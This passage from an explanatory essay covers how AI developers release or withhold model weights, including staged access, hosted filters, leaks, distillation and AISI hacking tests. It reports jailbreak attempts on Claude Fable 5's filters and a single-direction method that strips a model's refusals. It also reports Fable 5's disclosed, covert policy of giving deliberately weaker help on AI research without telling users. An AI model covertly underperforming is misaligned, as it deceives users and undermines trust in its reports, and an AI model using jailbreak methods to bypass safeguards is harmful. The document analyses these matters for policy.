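Now suppose the ten groups care only about the common good. Publishing the model would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this for certain, and each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

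Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. They derive *p* by assuming that each group's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each group has a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten.

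Wrongly holding back matters much less than wrongly releasing. If release would be beneficial and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly holding back, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, the group that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

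The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether publishing it was a mistake.

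Real AI developers face both problems at once. A company that expects to profit from a release may give too much weight to evidence that the release is safe. If this bias raised each group's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one wrongful release would rise from 65% to 89%.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the bias.

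Groups deciding whether to publish can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. A group that has overlooked a danger may change its mind when another points it out. But the groups may not know about each other, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. When the information itself is dangerous, sharing it widely enough to discuss it may amount to publishing it.

A group can also correct its judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, so it should ask what it would believe if every other group had considered release and decided against it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a group that is the only one able to act should do so whenever it estimates that the action's value is positive, but if four groups are able to act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 1, which is as large as a typical error.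 Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation. It is also harder with AI, because a competitor's decision not to publish is weak evidence of danger when the competitor makes its money by keeping its weights private.

Groups that can't agree on what to believe may still agree on who decides, whether by following an existing law or custom or by holding a vote. In the ten-group example, letting a single group decide for all ten would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 65% to 10%. Requiring a majority of six would cut it to about one in 7,000. Even requiring one other group to agree before anyone publishes would cut it to 26%.

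Deciding who should vote is hard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to act may leave out people who never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among companies with powerful models would leave out researchers who refused to build them, as well as everyone else the models might harm. But outsiders may not be able to judge the danger without seeing the information in dispute.

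### Objections to conformity

The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found it embarrassing that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church.

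They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse was a useful counterweight. They think this hostility is now much weaker in science. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that dissenters still lose funding and promotions, and that a general rule of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress. It argues that people who want others to hold back should point to specific harms instead.

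In machine learning, the custom is often to publish, so a researcher who withholds code is breaking with it. Urging researchers to follow the majority could therefore lead to more releases, unless the majority has considered the danger.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because years of later tests can catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, and gives future AI as an example because it is new, poorly regulated and might cause a catastrophe. Published weights fit this description well, because nobody can stop the release at a later stage if the developer has misjudged the danger.

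The same mathematics also counts against some forms of caution. Suppose that release would be beneficial, but ten reviewers can each veto it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the curse, in which one person can block an initiative that everyone else rightly supports. A rule that any serious objection stops publication would suppress a lot of useful work.

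The 65% figure also depends on the errors being independent, which is unlikely for AI developers. They hire from the same universities, read the same papers and often use the same tests. If all ten relied on one faulty test, they would all be right or wrong together. The chance of a wrongful release would then be 10%, the same as for a single group, but a majority vote would not reduce it. A comment on the LessWrong essay makes a similar point about nine-tenths of a population taking their opinions from one guru, whose view then looks like a consensus. Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring, because ten developers who have each tested a model differently provide much better evidence than ten who have read the same safety report.

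### Selfish reasons for secrecy

The payoff example also works in reverse. Suppose a group that publishes loses 3 because its rivals catch up, but every group, including the publisher, gains 2 because they all learn how to make their models safer. Publishing would leave a group 1 worse off, so none publishes, and each ends at 0 when it could have had 17 if all ten had published. Private incentives can therefore produce too little openness as well as too much.

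Secrecy protects a company's prices and can hide its mistakes from customers and regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. When such a company withholds weights and cites safety, outsiders can't tell from the decision alone how much safety mattered, because withholding them also protects its profits. Anthropic's refusal to sell the general public even hosted access to Mythos is better evidence of concern about safety, since the company gave up revenue, although it may have benefited from the publicity.

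The principle of conformity could also serve such companies. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues warned that it might help already powerful groups act together. If the leading developers agreed not to publish their weights, they would reduce the risk of misuse and protect themselves from cheaper competitors.

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will impose rules that it can afford but smaller competitors can't. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks had accused Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. Fortune countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

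Amodei had already answered the charge in July, in the statement Anthropic published. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei conceded that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but opposed it because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse a model. He wanted safety tests for both closed and open models, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

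His opposition to a ban that would have helped Anthropic counts in his favour. But he also supports tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Whatever his reasons, both measures would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

The same tests may also affect open and closed models differently. If testers find a problem, a company that hosts its model can add a filter or watch for misuse, while one that publishes weights can do neither after release. A strict standard would therefore stop more open models than closed ones. This would be justified if the open models were more dangerous, so it does not prove regulatory capture. It would be easier to judge whether the rules were fair from details such as who runs the tests, who pays for them and how capable a model must be before they apply.

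The other side's proposals deserve the same scrutiny. The signatories of Nvidia's letter asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, much of which would come from Nvidia's chips. But the signatories' interests don't always predict their positions. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell closed models and OpenAI had reportedly been warning policymakers about powerful open models that month.

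## Access through the developer's servers and release in stages

A company that keeps its weights private usually still wants people to use the model, so it offers access through its own servers. This lets the company control what customers do with the model. The company can also give access to a few people first and more later, and learn from how they use the model.

### How hosted controls work

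Someone who wants a hosted model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's computers first needs an account. Some providers ask for little more than an email address, but Anthropic requires a government identity document and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Anthropic can ban accounts that fail the check or connect from places it does not serve.

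The customer must also accept terms of use. These won't stop a criminal, but they set out the rules the provider will enforce. When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, it allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case, according to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022).

Next, the request goes through filters. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. A provider can also have a second model check each answer before the user receives it.

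An attacker might split a harmful task into twenty innocent-looking questions and ask them over several days. A filter that checks each request separately would probably miss this. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days and uses it to look for attacks that span many requests, as it explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Providers can also limit how many requests each customer makes, which slows both these attacks and distillation.

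Once the provider detects an attack, it can close the attacker's account, and the identity check can help prevent them from opening another. The provider can then update its filters to block the same trick for all users, or take the model out of service. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, when the US government ordered it to under export rules.

These layers depend on each other, since strong filters are of limited use if nobody monitors the traffic. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every "universal jailbreak", a method that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. It aims instead to make jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

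### What structured access adds

Shevlane describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and therefore thinks that arguments about publication start in the wrong place when they focus, as they tend to, on which information to release. A developer that hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it, much as a keycard opens only some of the rooms in a building. Some laboratories already work this way with DNA, printing sequences to order, and can screen each order for anything that might go into a weapon.

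Releasing only part of the information rarely works as well. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and could use the full model. Shevlane argues that any amount of information that is enough for the good uses of a model is also enough for the bad ones.

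Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. An open model can have use controls, such as trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them.

In principle, a developer could build both sorts of control into a model that runs on the user's machine. It could encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or make them so sensitive that fine-tuning ruins the model. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle, and more recent ideas have not made it much easier. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct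 the developer's part if it is small. Another method keeps the model encrypted while it runs, but current versions work only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion.

For now, structured access mostly means that a provider hosts the model. It can still make the model quite open, for example by letting customers fine-tune it on data that staff have checked or letting a scientist examine its inner workings. Shevlane proposes that developers decide how much of this access to offer, and to whom, instead of making a single choice between publishing the model and withholding it.

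### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented attempt to publish weights gradually. The company had trained the model in four sizes, and larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. It published the smallest first and used each interval to look for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of them at OpenAI, give the schedule in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*:

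| Month in 2019 | Weights in the published model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI also gave four universities early access to the larger models, under a non-commercial agreement or through an interface that let them generate text without receiving the weights. Cornell studied whether people believed fake news written by the model, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect its output.

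Some of the results were worrying. Cornell researchers had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and picked the most readable versions. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's versions credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to genuine *Times* articles. Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced text fairly consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but a simpler detector's accuracy fell from 88% to 74% as the models got larger.

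OpenAI published the full model anyway, mainly because it had found little sign that anyone was misusing the smaller ones. Its staff had monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found no code for misuse, only discussion of it by people who seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed this discussion to press coverage, and it had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence, though reasonable for amateurs, is weak for governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

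A second Cornell study gave OpenAI a better argument for releasing the largest model. When a script picked the samples instead of a person, the largest model's text was only slightly more credible than the second-largest model's, and this gap was smaller than the one between the second- and third-largest models. Most of the risk from credible writing therefore came from models that were already public.

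Critics responded with arguments and by building their own models. Grover's makers argued that publishing generators could help defenders. OpenAI accepted this but replied that publication also makes misuse possible and that no detector is perfect. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Anyone could therefore download a model much like OpenAI's during the last three months that OpenAI withheld its own.

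This is a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse, because persuading one of the two replicators to hold back was not enough to prevent a release. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination within the field, and OpenAI had few means of coordinating. OpenAI asked other groups how far along their replicas were, but mostly could not find out.

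Later attempts at staged release have failed in simpler ways. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Serious research on a model's social effects generally takes at least weeks, and often months or years.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5

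Since GPT-2, "staged release" has been used more loosely, usually to mean opening a hosted model to a few users before the rest. *Staged release*, an online forum post, questions whether this achieves much. It argues that most new models are only slightly better than the last, and that a company that tests its model well and monitors its users would learn little from a gradual release. The post makes an exception for when a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible, a point that, in its view, AI had not yet reached.

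In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to defenders through *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

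Glasswing gave software makers the head start that responsible disclosure depends on, since the partners could search and repair their own software before outsiders had a comparable tool. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws the partners fixed and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited, which is much harder to count than the flaws found.

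On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with the filters described above. Glasswing members were offered the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cybersecurity filters in place. This arrangement closely matches structured access, since what the model will do depends on who is using it.

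The evidence that Fable 5's filters work is good but incomplete. People seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak. The model complied with none of an outside tester's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But real attackers can keep trying over many messages, and the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

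The filters also hinder legitimate work. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affect some users more than others. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled most biology and chemistry questions, so a cancer researcher might hardly have been able to use Fable 5. Anthropic admitted that it had made the filters broader than it would like to release the model sooner.

Security professionals have gained access gradually. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into a "Specialized Access" tier. Security teams apply for a level based on the work they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is open to customers on any paid plan, but they need approval.

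### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In June the company had judged its filters strong enough to put a Mythos-class model on sale. Newer models reopened the question, and later ones probably will too, because filters that are adequate for one model may not be for a more capable successor. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as making safety and security measures keep pace with development.

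Unlike the release pause, two other measures in the same essay do not affect what the public can use now. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

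A voluntary pause costs the company sales, and customers may go to competitors. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The protection from a pause may be brief. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could soon offer similar abilities with weaker filters, or none.

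### A staged path to open weights

Anthropic uses stages to decide who may use a model that it intends to keep. Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, wants stages that can end in publication. Its proposal, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, describes what each kind of access would be for:

| Access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Limited inference (sending requests to the hosted model) | Selected defenders | Find weaknesses and patch them early |
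| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| White-box access, which shows the model's inner workings | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail and what the model could do without them |
| Monitored general access | The public | See how people misuse the model before the controls come off |
| Open weights | Anyone | Run, inspect and change the model freely |

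At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It might stop at any stage, or publish a model years later because defences had improved. The stages must also be quick, since defenders learn little of use from an outdated model.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most original stage. It gives customers many of the benefits of an open model, and the provider can still monitor their use and end their access. But fine-tuning lets customers do more harm than they could with ordinary requests. Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it stands to gain if other developers adopt this stage.

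Thinking Machines admits that it does not yet know what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes should halt progress or how to measure whether society is ready. Suppose 200 security teams use a model for three months and fix 5,000 flaws. Whether it is then safe to publish the model depends on how many flaws remain and how many organisations have installed the patches, and nobody knows either number. The company promises a more detailed framework. When it released its Inkling models, it used a simpler test, which was how much risk they added beyond that of open models already available.

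A trial with strong filters shows how people behave when the filters are on, but people who download the weights can turn them off. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning to test a model before publishing its weights will usually not want to restrict the training data, so that it can observe realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted makes the trial more informative but also more dangerous. Because publishing the weights is irreversible, it should require much stronger evidence than expanding a trial from 50 users to 200.

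### What outsiders lose

Researchers can send questions to a hosted model, but they usually can't look inside it, which limits safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow a model's refusals can be only by studying open weights. Those researchers found, for example, that altering a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove its refusals.

Researchers may not know which model they are testing. In the 319-page document that accompanied Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) shows that the limits covered work such as designing AI chips and the systems used to train large models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got a poor answer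 could not have told whether it was the model's best or a result of the limits.

The limits drew fierce criticism, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make them visible. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects the objections. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. The visible filters were less controversial. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls them frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to impose them.

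Users learned of the limits because Anthropic disclosed them in writing. The episode was short, but it shows how much users of a hosted model have to trust its developer.

Users also depend on the provider to keep the service running on acceptable terms. Businesses that adopted Fable 5 on its first day lost access on the fourth day. They also could not opt out of having their data stored for 30 days, although Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at it and not to train models on it.

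The broadest objection is that the developer decides how dangerous its model is, how good its filters are and who deserves an exception, even though it makes money from the result. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm they turn down may struggle to compete with one they accept.

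Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children without running the shops. Shevlane also argues that publishing a model spreads power less than people assume. It gives everyone the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it, and the powerful may benefit most. For example, making handcuffs widely available mainly helps the police, who are allowed to arrest people with them.

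The first reply is strong where governments have made such rules, but until they do, the company keeps the power. The second reply is right about surveillance software, which employees can hardly use on their employers. It is less convincing for Gladstein's dissident, who doesn't need power over other users, only a model that nobody can take away or monitor.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, and it has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Both steps are welcome, but the company can end any voluntary arrangement.

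### Guaranteed access for researchers

Shevlane suggests that governments could address the loss of research by requiring developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access, enough to test a model's inner workings. Independent civil-society bodies could set the standard for access instead.

Researchers might not need to hold the weights. A researcher could send the developer an analysis program to run on the model, and the developer could return the results. This protects the weights well, but it is slow for exploratory work, where each question depends on the last result. Approved researchers could instead work with the model directly through a special interface, after agreeing not to share anything that would help someone copy it. Shevlane leaves open how much they could see before they knew enough to rebuild the model.

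Someone also has to choose which researchers get access. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 suggests that leaving this to each developer is laborious, since every partnership required long negotiations over the terms. Solaiman and colleagues proposed vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, as happens with some genetic data. They warned that each extra partner makes a leak more likely, and said that private sharing should not exclude researchers with little computing power.

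Shevlane also proposes a central organisation that would host models from many developers and decide who gets what access. A small university laboratory could then offer structured access to its own model without building a secure service, and researchers would not need a company's permission to criticise it. But a single store of many developers' weights would be an attractive target for thieves.

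A right to test a model is of little use if the developer can cancel it after an embarrassing result or secretly supply a weakened version. A good rule would therefore have to cover who gets access, which version they receive and what they may publish. Even then, it would help only approved researchers, who might not have included the two Brown students who replicated GPT-2.

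## How withheld models get out

Keeping weights private gives a developer control only until someone else has a comparable model. Someone may steal the weights, train another model on the hosted model's answers, or build an equivalent independently. Theft can end the developer's control within hours. The other two routes usually take months, and how much defenders gain from a model being withheld depends largely on the length of that delay.

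### Theft and leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA model, which it shared only with approved researchers. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a BitTorrent copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within about a week a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model in much the same way. Neither leak seems to have required hacking, because the developers had already sent the files to outsiders.

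A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines avoids this risk, but it still has to worry about hackers and dishonest staff. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what they can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days and $1,000 |
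| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years and $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require the precautions any careful company takes. For the higher ones, a developer must keep very few copies of the weights, let hardly anyone read them and protect them with special hardware while the model runs. RAND concluded that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

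Leading developers don't say they have reached RAND's top security level. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard protected against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. That is close to RAND's level 3, without the hardest insider cases. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended about level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are targets, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company meets them. In November 2026, Amodei decided to delay Anthropic's next training run, mainly to protect its weights better, which suggests the company did not think its existing security was good enough for a stronger model.

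The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal unnoticed. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, even at one byte per weight. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief needs nearly 12 days to copy the model, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic included such a limit in its 2025 measures.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. An engineer can explain in a minute an idea that cut training costs by a third, and can take it to a new employer without copying a file. A company can restrict the weights to a handful of people, but hundreds of researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs. Someone who steals only the methods, however, still has to pay for the training. Source code falls in between, since it is small enough to copy quickly and a good engineer can rewrite the important parts from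 memory. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into an internal forum the year before where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but had not reached the systems on which the company builds its models.

### Learning from a model's answers

A developer can distill a hosted model without breaking in. It opens accounts with the provider, sends the model many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. In March 2023, a Stanford team collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model this way and used them to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's did, and the project cost less than $600.

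Alpaca was less capable than it looked. Gudibande and colleagues tested models of this kind in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and found that people often rated the models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style much more thoroughly than its knowledge, and they improved very little on tasks that their training examples did not cover.

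Distillation works better when the examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics. Providers of closed models can make this harder by hiding the full reasoning from customers. Distillation also can't directly transfer an ability that the hosted model never shows. If filters block every request for help with an advanced cyberattack, for example, the copier gets no examples of one.

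The dispute over distillation intensified in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so limiting each customer's use would have done little to prevent the collection. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

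The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did well in general programming but much worse in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. This fits the accusation, but the gap could also be because Moonshot put less effort into training the model to hack. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect Fable's answers and train on them, and Fable was out of service for part of that time. Distillation could therefore have improved the final stage of training, but it could hardly have produced the whole model.

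Withholding weights does not prevent distillation as long as the developer sells access to the model. The developer can make distillation harder by offering the model only to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then it gives up most of the revenue. Governments are also considering legal action against distillation.

### Building an equivalent

The two Brown students published their version of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the original. They adapted the public code of Grover, the fake-news generator, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done.

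GPT-3 took much longer to replicate. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and outsiders could not get the weights of a comparable model until Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers two years later. OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights and training code, but its paper gave the architecture and the hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how much the weights change at each step. Finding good settings can take many expensive trial runs. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, could not afford those runs for its 20-billion-weight model, GPT-NeoX-20B, so it based the settings on GPT-3's.

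It is possible to estimate roughly how much such details save. Each range below has about a 90% chance of containing the true figure:

| Material | Who uses it | Likely saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's published settings | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of the computing cost, or about $440,000 | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's published settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
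| Training code, if OpenAI had published it | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to process it, if available | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are informed guesses, based on case studies and conversations with researchers. They support Shevlane and Dafoe's point that code is most useful to weaker teams, since Meta's engineers could write their own fairly quickly. They also suggest that secrecy about code and data caused only a small part of the two-year delay, most of which probably came from a shortage of money, chips and experienced engineers.

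Outsiders could download OPT-175B, a model equivalent to GPT-3, two years after GPT-3 was announced. This seems to have made little difference to the leaders, since Google and DeepMind had already trained better models by then. Whether companies published the details of a new advance immediately mattered more. In 2020, even companies that kept their weights secret usually published such details immediately, which helped with recruitment and made their results more credible.

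Several companies now have the money, chips and engineers that were scarce in 2020, and replication has become much faster. Researchers now usually measure the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, for this reason. They cannot tell from the lag whether the second developer copied the closed model, distilled it or worked independently, but defenders face much the same problem in each case.

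### AISI's tests of hacking skills

Some of the most detailed measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

The institute began with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

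The models then attacked simulated computer networks. In one called The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the leading models for hacking.

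AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who waits half a year may therefore pay much less for the same ability. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who tried again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

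AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it tested fewer networks than tasks. The networks had no security staff, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-defended company. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may be slightly stronger than they appeared.

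The most important limitation was that the results could not show how quickly open models would catch up with the newest leading models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only models from before that jump.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

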